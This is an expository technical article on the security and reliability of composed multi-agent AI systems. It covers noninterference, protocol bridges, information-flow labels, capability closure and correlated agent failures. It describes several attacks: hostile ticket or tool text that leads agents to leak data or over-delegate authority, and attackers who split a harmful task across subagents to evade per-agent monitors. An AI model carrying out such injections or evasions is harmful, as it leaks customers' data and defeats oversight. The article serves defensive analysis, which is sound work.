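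Both examples depend on feedback, in which information leaves a component and later returns to it or to something it is compared with. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when components are joined without feedback. An orchestrator that reads each subagent's reply before writing the next request constantly creates feedback. A fixed script that passes results only from the database to the letters avoids it, which is another reason to prefer scripted workflows for sensitive data.

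The problem also affects several practical programming tools, including Jif and JSFlow. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each satisfy the version of noninterference these tools enforce and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

### Stronger conditions and their costs

Researchers responded by looking for stricter conditions that still hold when systems are joined. McCullough proposed restrictiveness, which roughly requires that a secret input change nothing that could affect the system's later public behaviour. System B fails because one secret input just before "stop" changes what it announces. McLean and Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, discuss several alternatives.

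| Condition | Requirement | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Restrictiveness | A secret input leaves the public part of the system's state unchanged | Every component must accept any input at any time, which Mantel considers quite restrictive |
| Separability | Every possible secret history can occur with every possible public history | It forbids public events from influencing secret ones |
| Noninference | If somebody deletes all secret events from a trace, the system could still have produced the rest | It forbids some harmless outputs, yet allows an added secret input to change public ones |

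Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) show in *A General Theory of Security Properties* how restrictive separability and noninference can be. A system whose only secret activity is to copy public events into a confidential log violates both properties, even though nobody outside learns anything from the log. Zakinthinos and Lee propose a weaker condition that allows such a log and prove that it still composes. Like the other properties, it does not account for probabilities.

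Over decades of military computing, systems that separate several levels of secrecy have been surprisingly expensive to build and run, according to *Multilevel Security*. Programs take on the classification of whatever they read and pass it on to whatever they write, so more and more material ends up overclassified. Many ordinary applications also need rewriting before they can run on these systems.

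Strict noninterference would also forbid some statements the billing company may want to allow. For example, "this fault affected 40 customers" is harmless but violates noninterference because it depends on other people's records. Somebody has to approve an exception, and the exceptions need checking too.

Nobody knows how to prove that a language model reading secret and public text together satisfies restrictiveness. The workable method is to keep the secret out of the model's input. If ordinary code builds each packet from one customer's record and a new mail agent session writes each letter, the wording cannot depend on records the session never received, apart from any covert exchange through shared resources. The orchestrator must not write the requests after reading all forty records, because its choice of words or dates could carry information from one customer to another.

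A tester can look for remaining leaks by changing one customer's record and comparing everyone else's letters. Because letters also vary between runs, the tester has to run the system many times with each version of the record and compare how often each result occurs, and small leaks take a great many runs to detect.

### Protocols joined by a bridge

Agents from different vendors communicate through published protocols, and joining two protocols raises similar problems. MCP connects a model to tools, while Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to each other. A program called a bridge can pass results between them. In the billing job, the ticket reader could use MCP and a vendor's mail agent could use A2A.

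Zheng and Zhang look for what can go wrong at a bridge. They collect the requirements in a protocol's documents (37 clauses from eight documents for MCP) and translate them into TLA⁺, Lamport's formal language, keeping the protocol's own actions separate from accidents and from an attacker's actions. A model checker then searches a small version of the system for violations of 11 security principles. When it finds a violation, it returns the trace that leads to it, which the researchers can replay against real software.

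Zheng and Zhang found 33 violations when they examined five protocols separately. They then modeled five combinations of protocols or servers and set 21 requirements for the combinations. The model checker found violations of 20. In one model, hostile text in a tool's output passes through a bridge and leads an A2A agent to delegate more authority than it received. In another, an operation that needs the user's consent under one protocol goes through a second protocol that has no consent step. They identify this as a confused deputy. The most widely used arrangement, in which one tool server forwards requests to another, violated all five of its requirements.

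Zheng and Zhang emphasise that no analysis of a single protocol could have detected the 20 violations. That is partly true by definition, because the requirements concern the bridge, and a model of one protocol has no bridge. Each protocol also had violations of its own, so the results are weaker than McCullough's, which concerns components that are secure alone. They do show that a gap in one protocol can cause harm in another whose designers had no reason to expect it. In contract terms, each protocol assumes something about the bridge that no document requires the bridge to guarantee.

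The findings are also preliminary. The models contain only two or three agents and two capabilities. A violation found in such a small model is real for that model, but finding none is little evidence about larger systems. People interpreted the protocol documents to build the models, so some violations could come from errors in interpretation. The paper's introduction reports that 42 tests on real software confirmed violations, but a later passage describes this testing as still in progress. Zheng and Zhang are withholding the full traces until the affected developers have had time to respond. The figure of 20 out of 21 describes what the specifications permit, not how often attacks on real bridges succeed.

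### Tracking where data came from

Several recent defences try to limit what hostile text can do if it misleads a model. The software developer Simon Willison proposed one that uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and can only return values. In the billing job, the quarantined model would read each ticket and return a customer number, a charge number and a type of complaint from a fixed list, so the note about customer 12 would never reach the orchestrator's plan.

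The returned values can still be false. An attacker could supply someone else's customer number, for example. Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data. Each value carries a label that lists its sources, and anything computed from several values carries all of their labels:

label(result) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ …

Tools with serious effects check the labels before they act. The mail tool would reject a letter if its label includes any customer other than the recipient, or if the address came from a ticket. These checks would have blocked both the ticket attack and the original leak to forty customers.

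Labels compose much as permissions do. If every component passes them on correctly, the final letter carries the label of every source that went into it, by induction over the steps of a run. The check concerns a single run, so the ordinary rules for contracts apply. But a handoff in plain prose carries no labels unless the surrounding software adds them. Labels can also become too broad. An orchestrator that has read all forty records would put forty customers' labels on every request it writes, and the mail tool would block every letter. This is the military's overclassification problem again, and using a separate session for each customer avoids it.

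The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several systems of this kind. CaMeL separates the plan from the data and restricts how outside data can influence the agent. FIDES enforces labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness. Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call, and NeuroTaint is designed to track influence through the language model as well as ordinary code.

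*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL and FIDES achieve strong results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. But success against known attacks is weaker than a guarantee, and it does not show that labels survive handoffs between agents. The paper also argues that tracking protects only the parts of a system it covers, and that it rarely covers all of them.

One of its examples from CaMeL concerns an instruction that never runs. Suppose a script sets customer 7's refund date to Monday, then changes it to Friday if customer 8's refund is large. If the refund is small, the second instruction does not run, and "Monday" carries no label from customer 8. Customer 7 can still infer from the date that customer 8's refund was small. The tracker misses this leak because it follows only the instructions that run, and the date reveals that the second one did not. To stay usable, such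 systems also relax their rules in places, and *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that these deliberate exceptions are hard to audit.

Isolation also conflicts with the need to pass on context. An orchestrator that never sees ticket text cannot act on a customer's request for a letter by post. The developer could let the quarantined model return one more value, "post only" or "no restriction". A ticket could then rule out a way of contacting the customer but could not add an address. A stranger who abused this field could delay a letter by having it posted to the address on file, but could not redirect it.

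## Capabilities that arise only in combination

The rule that a subagent may hold only permissions its parent also holds limits each agent separately, but not what several agents can do by combining their permissions. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a simple mathematical model of this problem and concludes that checking agents one at a time can never guarantee a safe system. The central theorem is correct, but the conclusion is too broad, and several of the paper's other results are false.

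### Rules that need several capabilities at once

A capability is anything a system can do, such as reading a file or sending an e-mail. In Spera's model, a rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in the set S also gains every capability in the set T. A capability hypergraph is a list of capabilities together with a list of such rules. (An ordinary graph links single points, while a hypergraph can link whole sets.)

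The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything a system can reach if it starts with A and keeps applying the rules. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains A and that, for every rule (S, T), contains T whenever it contains S. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The attack through a support ticket in the billing job fits this model. The capabilities are:

- t: read support tickets
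- r: read customer records
- e: send e-mail to any address
- a: have an address that a stranger supplied
- w: write to a stranger
- x: disclose a customer's record to a stranger (forbidden)

Three rules connect them:

1. {t} → {a}, because a stranger can put an address in a ticket.
2. {a, e} → {w}
3. {r, w} → {x}

Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter, which starts at the number of capabilities the rule needs. It takes the available capabilities from a queue one at a time and, for each capability, subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds the rule's results to the queue. The billing system starts with capabilities t, r and e.

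| Capability taken | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | New capability |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| (start) | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| t | 0 | 2 | 2 | a |
| r | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| e | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | w |
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | x |
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The closure contains x, so the system is unsafe. The calculation is fast even for large systems. With n capabilities and m rules that each need at most k capabilities, the number of steps grows in proportion to n + mk.

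The ticket reader starts with t, the database agent with r and the mail agent with e, and each is safe alone. Every pair is safe too:

- cl({t, r}) = {t, r, a}
- cl({t, e}) = {t, e, a, w}
- cl({r, e}) = {r, e}

A tester who checked every agent and then every pair of agents would find nothing wrong.

### Safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera proves that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union, using only three capabilities, u, v and f. Only f is forbidden, and the one rule is {u, v} → {f}, which means that u and v together produce f.

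- cl({u}) = {u}, which is safe.
- cl({v}) = {v}, which is safe.
- cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}, which is unsafe.

The proof depends on a rule that requires two capabilities together. If every rule required only one, any capability reachable from the union of two safe sets would already be reachable from one of them, so the union would always be safe.

The same reasoning gives a test for a group of any size. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one of its members. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. Removing capabilities one at a time from an unsafe combination, until losing any other would make it safe, leaves a minimal unsafe set. Conversely, adding capabilities never shrinks a closure, so any set that includes an unsafe set is also unsafe.

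The billing rules have four minimal unsafe sets: {x}, {r, w}, {r, a, e} and {r, t, e}. The three agents together hold {r, t, e}, so the developer has to remove r, t or e. The easiest change is to replace e with a narrower capability that sends e-mail only to addresses on file. Rule 2 then no longer applies, the closure no longer contains x, and the company can still e-mail its customers.

Spera recommends computing all the minimal unsafe sets once and comparing each new group of agents with the list. But the list can be very long. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients, and either of two tools can supply each ingredient, there are 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets of tools, or about a million. Running the closure algorithm on the group's combined capabilities is a much faster way to check whether the group is unsafe. The list is more useful to a developer who is deciding how to divide tools among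 agents.

Spera grants that the phenomenon was already known. Logicians had met it in rules of the form "if p and q, then f", and security researchers had spent decades studying attackers who combine privileges. The application to AI agents is new. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the model is equivalent to a basic form of Datalog, a database query language, and that joint rules have this effect wherever they occur. The link to Datalog is useful in practice because database researchers have methods for updating a result after a small change. A company that adds one tool can therefore recalculate only the capabilities that tool affects.

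### Three results that fail

Spera claims that closures have diminishing returns, or submodularity, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. The example with u, v and f contradicts this. In a system that starts with nothing, u alone adds 1 capability, v alone adds 1, and the two together add 3. Under submodularity, the two together could add at most 2. Spera's proof wrongly treats the number of capabilities in the closure as a rank function, a kind of measure that does have diminishing returns.

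The error invalidates a guarantee that Spera derives from submodularity, that repeatedly picking the capability with the largest immediate gain achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose u and v unlock 100 further capabilities, but only together, while two other capabilities each unlock one on their own. With two picks, this method misses the joint effect of u and v, which is the kind of effect the model is supposed to reveal. It picks the other two and ends up with 4 capabilities instead of 102.

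Another theorem states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any problem in that class, but the definition of a minimal unsafe set supplies one for this problem:

1. Compute the closure of the set and confirm that it contains a forbidden capability.
2. Leave out each member in turn, and confirm that the closure of the rest contains none.

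Checking whether a set with b members is a minimal unsafe set takes at most b + 1 closure computations, one for the whole set and one for each member left out, so {r, t, e} takes four. Smaller subsets don't need checking because they cannot reach more. The theorem could therefore be true only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Spera's proof treats as hard the problem of deciding whether a set is a minimal transversal (a transversal shares a member with every set on a list), but that can be tested just as quickly. Spera repeats the theorem's claim in the Datalog paper. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long because there may be so many.

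The third error affects a proposed audit of the capabilities that a system could safely acquire next. According to a lemma in the paper, every safe addition is the one missing capability for some rule. But u is a counterexample, because a system with no capabilities can safely acquire it while lacking both capabilities that the only rule requires. An auditor who relied on the lemma could overlook the first capability in a dangerous pair. Another part of the audit ranks capabilities by gain, but u would appear only if the ranking were long enough.

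None of these errors affects the main theorem, the coalition test or the closure algorithm. Correcting the claim about coNP-completeness helps developers, because it means they can check a suspected minimal unsafe set quickly.

### How common joint dependencies are

Spera examined 900 sequences of tool calls and found that 42.6% contained at least one joint dependency, a step that needs several earlier results at once. The rate was 47.4% for sequences from the ToolBench dataset and 36.5% for those from TaskBench. TaskBench supplies its own dependency labels. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies, and two people labelled a tenth of the sequences by hand. Their labels agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

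Neither collection records deployed agents at work, although Spera calls these real trajectories. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built ToolBench, described in *ToolLLM*, by sampling combinations of online services, having ChatGPT write instructions that would need them, and then having it search for a sequence of calls that worked. For *TaskBench*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) sampled single tools, chains and branching graphs in the ratio 3:7:8, and had GPT-4 write a request to fit each one. Spera used the branching graphs, so the 36.5% largely reflects how Shen and colleagues sampled.

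Joint dependencies are also usually harmless. In Spera's travel example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The 42.6% therefore supports including joint rules in the model, but it does not estimate how often safe agents combine into an unsafe system. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks but had no results yet. The Datalog paper, however, attributes the same 42.6% to sessions at a telecoms company.

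*ChainFuzzer* (2026) offers more direct evidence of danger. It reports 365 security flaws in 20 agent applications, and about 83% of those flaws needed more than one tool. The method was designed to look for multi-tool flaws, so their share among all flaws may be lower.

*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) is the source of the telecoms example, in which a billing agent and a payment agent are supposed to be safe separately but able to export customer accounts in bulk together. Under the paper's own rules, however, each agent can reach the export alone, because both can classify a customer's request and look up the customer. Classifying the request gives access to billing data, doing both gives access to payment data, and the two kinds of data together allow the export. Running the closure algorithm on either agent alone would have found the problem, so this is not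 a failure of composition.

### When local checks lose nothing

The example with u and v is one case of a general condition. Let Xᵢ be the set of things agent i might do, and let S be the set of safe combinations, each with one choice from every Xᵢ. A local check accepts some part Lᵢ of Xᵢ, and the system passes if every agent passes. The combinations that pass are then the product

L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ,

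which contains every way of choosing one accepted behaviour per agent. The checks let no danger through if this product lies inside S, and they reject nothing safe if S lies inside the product. Both are true only if the two sets are equal. Local checks can therefore decide safety without loss if and only if the set of safe combinations is itself a product of local sets.

For two agents, swapping partners tests whether the set of safe pairs is a product. If (a, b) and (a′, b′) are both safe, then (a, b′) and (a′, b) must be safe as well. Maier's family of components, in which any two are safe together unless they are copies of each other, fails this test. Spera's example fails it too. One agent may or may not hold u, and the other may or may not hold v. Three of these four combinations are safe, but a product here can have only 0, 1, 2 or 4 members.

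When the condition fails, a developer can still use local checks by choosing a product that fits inside the safe set. This excludes some safe combinations, and how many depends on the requirement.

| Requirement on two agents | A safe local rule | What the rule gives up |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Each uses only approved tools | Check each agent's tools | Nothing |
| They never hold both u and v | Never give the first agent u | One of the three safe combinations |
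| They spend at most 100,000 tokens together | Allow each agent 50,000 | Half of the safe range, including 70,000 and 20,000 |
| Their two probabilities add up to 1 | Fix both numbers in advance | Every safe pair except one |

The last row is the worst case. If a rule allowed each agent to answer either 0.4 or 0.6, both could answer 0.6.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies this case with language models. A forecast is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Suppose one agent gives a Republican victory a probability of 0.6 and another gives a Democratic victory 0.6. Each forecast is coherent alone, but together they are incoherent, because the two probabilities should add up to 1 in a two-party race. If a system relied on both forecasts, it might pay $0.60 for a ticket on each candidate that returns $1 if that candidate wins. The two tickets would cost $1.20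 and return $1 whoever won.

Kotawala considers systems in which each question belongs to one agent and the orchestrator copies the agents' answers into a joint forecast. Coherent agents always produce a coherent joint forecast if and only if the set of coherent joint forecasts equals the product of the agents' sets of coherent forecasts. If it is smaller than the product, the agents can give forecasts that are each coherent but form an incoherent joint forecast.

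In the main experiment, Kotawala assigned related questions at random to four models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Software first made each model's own answers coherent, so any remaining conflict came from combining the models. Across 1,876 groups of questions, the share with incoherent answers depended on how the questions were related:

- Exactly one of several outcomes must happen: 94%
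- An event and its opposite: 66%
- Two events and "at least one of them happens": 43%
- Two events and "both happen": 33%

These shares count even tiny discrepancies. Kotawala also measures the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent forecast, which is 0.14 for the two answers of 0.6. Conflicts were no rarer in a rerun of the first type with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, where 97.8% of the groups were incoherent. But the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072, and only 43% of the groups were off by more than 0.05.

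Telling the agents about the constraint helped only partly. For 20 groups, Kotawala showed each agent all possible outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add to 1, and the other agents' earlier answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but three groups got worse and none became fully coherent.

Handling the answers together worked much better. Ordinary code can usually fix a group of the first type in about a millisecond by subtracting an equal share of the excess from every answer, but someone must first have written down how the questions are related. When a frontier reasoning model acted as orchestrator and could repeatedly question the agents, it produced no incoherent forecasts in 200 attempts, but it used nearly seven times as many calls. Neither method ensures accurate forecasts, since coherent probabilities can still be wrong.

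### What a contract can still do

Spera concludes that checking components individually and then combining them cannot formally guarantee that a system is safe. This is true if each check covers only the agent's own capabilities. But a contract can also include an assumption about the other agents, such as "assuming no partner holds v, this agent's work cannot lead to f". An agent that holds v breaks that assumption, and comparing the contracts reveals the conflict, so the theorem doesn't rule out compositional assurance.

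Normally, an agent that holds u cannot see what the other agents hold, so the software that grants permissions has to enforce this assumption too. Before each grant, it can add the new capability to everything it has already granted, compute the closure, and refuse the grant if the closure contains a forbidden capability. This also works when the orchestrator creates subagents during a run, an advantage of Spera's model over contracts written for a fixed list of parts.

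The check catches only the dangers its rules describe. The three billing rules miss the leak to forty customers, which needed only r and e. They also don't account for the coding agent, which could write its own mail program if it had network access. Adding the rule "r and e together allow a leak" would make the check reject any system that can write to customers about their charges, since that requires both capabilities. The model also assumes that agents can freely combine whatever capabilities they hold and never lose one, so it can reject a system whose handoffs keep two dangerous capabilities apart.

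Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, avoid banning useful combinations by attaching the restriction to the data. In their example, an agent reads a salary file, fetches public pay figures, summarises both and e-mails the summary to a mailing list. The agent has permission for every call, but the e-mail discloses salaries that should stay inside the company. ChainCaps gives each piece of data a set of permitted destinations, B. Anything an agent makes from several pieces may go only where all of them may go:

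B(result) ⊆ B(input 1) ∩ B(input 2) ∩ …

As with delegated permissions, the set of permitted destinations can only shrink, so no sequence of tools can add a destination that one of the sources lacked. If each customer's record may go only to that customer's address, a list of forty customers' records can't be e-mailed to anyone.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 82 tasks with five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Without the defence, between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, at most 4.8% succeeded, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The results depended heavily on how well people had described each tool and data source. In one comparison, the defence blocked every attack when it used experts' descriptions, but only 27.3% when it used naive ones. As with information-flow labels, the guarantee covers only data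 movements that the enforcing software can observe.

These defences assume that the system's operator wants them to work. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers divided a harmful task into harmless-looking parts for separate subagents. The product condition applies to requests as well as tools. If the harm depends on the combination, a filter that judges each request alone must either refuse some harmless work or let some harmful combinations through. Anderson cites research in which monitors that followed one agent at a time failed against this kind of division. Because the attackers controlled the orchestrator, the company that supplied the model would have had to do the checking, by comparing requests across subagents.

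## Failure probabilities when agents share a model

A language-model agent meets its contract in only some runs, so a developer has to know how the agents' success rates combine across a system. This depends on whether the agents tend to fail in the same runs, which testing each agent alone doesn't reveal.

### From single steps to a chain

Let pᵢ be the probability that step i of a job succeeds. If the job succeeds only when every step does, the chain rule of probability gives

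P(all succeed) = P(1 succeeds) × P(2 succeeds, given 1) × P(3 succeeds, given 1 and 2) × …

The probability that all m steps succeed is exactly the product of each step's probability of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. A tester who checks the steps separately knows only their individual success probabilities, p₁, p₂, …, pₘ. If the steps fail independently, earlier successes don't affect later ones, so the probability that all of them succeed is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ. For twenty independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

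Without independence, the separate percentages only confine the answer to a range, called the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The job can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. Its success rate is lowest when the failures overlap as little as possible, so that each one spoils a different run. If twenty steps each fail in 5% of runs, the job succeeds 95% of the time when they all fail in the same runs, but never succeeds when they all fail in different runs. Test results for the individual steps can't distinguish between these two cases.

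The floor is zero when the average success rate is at or below 1 − 1/m, and rises quickly above that. Twenty steps at 99.9% have a floor of 98.0% and a product of 98.02%, so it hardly matters whether very reliable steps fail independently.

### Chains gain and checkers lose

Suppose a writer and a reviewer each fail on 5% of cases, where the reviewer fails if it would miss an error. Let c be the covariance of their failures, that is, the probability that both fail minus the product of their separate failure probabilities. Then

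P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + c

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c

| | Never fail together | Independent | Always fail together |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Both succeed | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |
| Both fail | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |

In a plain chain, both agents must succeed, so positive dependence makes the chain more reliable than the product of their success rates suggests. A system with a reviewer fails only when both agents fail, which positive dependence makes more likely. An increase of 4.75 percentage points is a modest improvement in the chain's success rate, but the same increase in the reviewed system's failure rate makes that rate twenty times as high.

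Dependence between steps changes how failures cluster but not their average number. If twenty steps each fail 5% of the time and always fail together, all twenty fail in 5% of runs and none fail in the rest.

For longer chains, positive dependence between every pair of agents does not guarantee that the product of their success rates is a safe estimate. Suppose three agents each succeed half the time, and each pair succeeds together in 26% of runs, slightly more than the 25% that independence predicts. All three could succeed together in only 2% of runs, compared with the product of 12.5%. This happens if exactly one agent fails in 72% of runs, split evenly among the three, and all three fail in 26%.

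Assuming independence can also understate how often a majority vote fails. If three agents each fail on 5% of cases independently, at least two of them fail on about 0.7%. If they always fail together, the vote fails on 5%, the same rate as a single agent. The worst case is 7.5%, higher than any single agent's rate, and occurs when every failure is shared by exactly two agents.

### The composition theorem of Agent Behavioral Contracts

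Bhardwaj, whose contract format the mail agent's contract follows, proves that the contracts of two agents in a chain combine under four conditions. If the database agent passes packets to the mail agent, they are:

- **Interface compatibility (C1).** The database agent's output has the form that the mail agent expects.
- **Assumption discharge (C2).** The database agent's guarantees, together with a condition on the handoff itself, imply the mail agent's preconditions.
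- **Governance consistency (C3).** The database agent's rules allow no action that the mail agent's rules forbid.
- **Recovery independence (C4).** After the database agent repairs a soft violation, the result still meets the mail agent's preconditions.

C1 and C2 appear in the basic rule for contracts. C3 is too strict as written, because specialised agents are supposed to have different permissions. For example, C3 fails if the mail agent may never change a charge but the database agent may. A developer can avoid this by applying each rule only to the agent whose contract contains it.

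With probabilities, the theorem needs a fifth condition. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the two agents keep their contracts, and p_h the probability that the handoff works. Condition C5 requires that, once the handoff has worked, the second agent's chance of keeping its contract doesn't depend on what happened inside the first. The chain then keeps the combined contract with probability at least

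p_A × p_h × p_B,

and the tolerated deviations add up. In Bhardwaj's example, five agents at 0.95 with four handoffs at 0.98 give 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.714. The Fréchet floor for the same nine events is 0.67, so a developer who doesn't trust C5 gives up only about four percentage points here.

The proof applies the chain rule to three events: the first agent keeps its contract, the handoff works, and the second agent keeps its contract. C5 allows Bhardwaj to replace the last factor with p_B, the figure from separate tests. A developer can avoid assuming C5 by measuring that factor directly, testing the mail agent on packets that the database agent produced in runs where it kept its contract.

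Bhardwaj did not test C5, but wrote that it holds when agents run as separate instances of a model or use different providers. The paper is also inconsistent about what happens when C5 fails. Bhardwaj warned in one remark that a shared model makes the product too optimistic, but wrote in the appendix that the product is conservative under positive correlation. The claim in the appendix is correct for a chain of two agents.

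### The test of independence

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested whether agents fail independently. They fixed their hypotheses, sample sizes and main statistic before collecting the results. In each of 18,000 missions, one agent worked on a small retail or finance task, such as order arithmetic, applying a refund policy or screening against a watchlist, and then handed over to another agent. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had kept every hard clause of its contract, so a judge's errors could not create a false correlation.

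The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized open model. The second agent ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B) in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the remaining 6,000.

When both agents ran Mistral Small, at least one failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of those, or 90.0%. Independent agents with the same failure rates would have overlapped in about 24%. The results also show the benefit to a chain. Both agents succeeded in 59.7% of missions, while the product of their success rates is only 38.1%. (The registered hypotheses predicted this gap but called the product "anti-conservative", which has the direction backwards for a chain.)

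The last column of this table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model of the second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, where either does | Log odds ratio | Second agent succeeds, where the first fails |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 6.66 | 8.0% |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 4.88 | 2.8% |
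| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% | 4.67 | 12.7% |

The log odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing after the first has failed with its odds after the first has succeeded. Zero means no association, and 6.66 means the odds are almost 800 times as high after a failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer this measure because it separates how closely two agents' failures match from how often each agent fails. By this measure, changing the model clearly weakened the association. Changing the vendor as well made no reliable further difference. The log odds ratios for Ministral and Gemma differ by 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55.

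The simple overlap is a misleading measure of independence here because Ministral, the model from the same vendor, is weaker. It failed alone in 757 missions, which enlarges the group of missions where either agent failed and so lowers its overlap. This makes it appear more independent than the other model, at 73.6% against 79.4%.

The last column is more useful than either measure to a company choosing a backup. Ministral succeeded in only 2.8% of the missions where the first agent failed, a lower rate than a second copy of Mistral Small achieved, so a weaker model can be a worse backup even when its failures are less correlated. The rates in this column are probably lower than a true backup would achieve, because the second agent here had to work from the first agent's faulty output.

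That dependence on faulty output could also explain part of the correlation. To separate the effects, the researchers ran two more arrangements in which agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's results. The correlation appeared in both, and sharing a model strengthened it. In one arrangement, two of the three workers always ran Mistral Small while the third worker's model changed. The correlation between the two unchanged workers stayed the same in all 15 comparisons, so a change in the tasks or the service is unlikely to have caused the main result.

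The experiment refutes the broader idea that separate instances of a model fail independently. It doesn't test C5 itself, because it counted failures in all runs and C5 concerns only runs in which the handoff worked.

Task difficulty is probably another cause. If some missions are too hard for any model of this size and the rest are easy, even unrelated models will fail together. The 79.4% overlap between models from different vendors suggests that much of the correlation comes from a source like this. The second agent misses the error whatever the cause, but changing the model helps less when the cause is task difficulty.

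### How far the result reaches

The main results come from one mid-sized model and two possible replacements, with replies capped at 160 tokens, so they are not estimates for frontier models. Failure rates near 40% are also much higher than a company would accept in a working system. The replacement models differed in both ability and training, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the two. One replacement from each kind of vendor is too few to support a general rule about vendors.

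A smaller run used a stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, with Mistral Small as the second. Grok failed in 33 of 1,901 missions (1.7%), and Mistral Small failed in 5.9%, including all 33 in which Grok failed. This suggests that the agents' failures remain dependent when failures are rare. However, 33 cases are few, and in a handoff one agent's mistake can cause the other's. A run with a model from Meta produced too many empty replies to be informative.

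The experiment also had no reviewer, because the second agent did its own part of the job. Finding a mistake may be easier than avoiding one, so the 8.0% in the table does not measure the share of a writer's errors that a reviewer with the same model would catch.

The judge in the earlier example stopped 90% of the letters that disclosed something about another customer. A developer needs to measure that rate on mistakes the mail agent really makes. If a tester measured it on planted mistakes, and the judge shares the mail agent's blind spots, the true rate could be much lower. At a catch rate of 50%, five times as many bad letters would go out. Ordinary code can do some checks, such as comparing addresses with the database, without using a language model that might share the mail agent's blind spots.

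### Errors that many models share

Studies of question-answering also find that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using models from different vendors therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

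A joint failure is easier to detect if the two answers differ, because an orchestrator that compares them can at least detect the disagreement and call a person. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses two measures: how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The 90.0% figure comes from the first measure.

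Models often make the same error, so there is no disagreement to notice. On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting did not always select it. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, though giving weak models the same vote as the best one probably contributed too.

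When every model in a group answers a question wrongly, no method of selecting among their answers can be right. If this happens on a share β of questions, any such method can be right on at most 1 − β. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured β for 67 models and found it close to zero on multiple-choice tests but above zero on open-ended mathematics and code. Estimates of β based on correlations between pairs of models were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low, so data about pairs can make a large group of models look much safer than it is.

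### A floor that doesn't assume independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a certificate that uses measured co-failures without assuming how the agents depend on each other. For example, suppose three agents each succeed in 60% of missions, each pair succeeds together in 46.5%, and all three succeed together with unknown probability x.

1. Agents 1 and 2 succeed while agent 3 fails with probability 0.465 − x, and the same goes for agents 1 and 3 while agent 2 fails.
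2. Agent 1 therefore succeeds alone with probability 0.6 − x − 2(0.465 − x), which equals x − 0.33.
3. A probability can't be negative, so x is at least 0.33.

It also can't exceed 0.465, the rate for each pair. The Fréchet lower bound, which uses only the three separate success rates, would have been zero.

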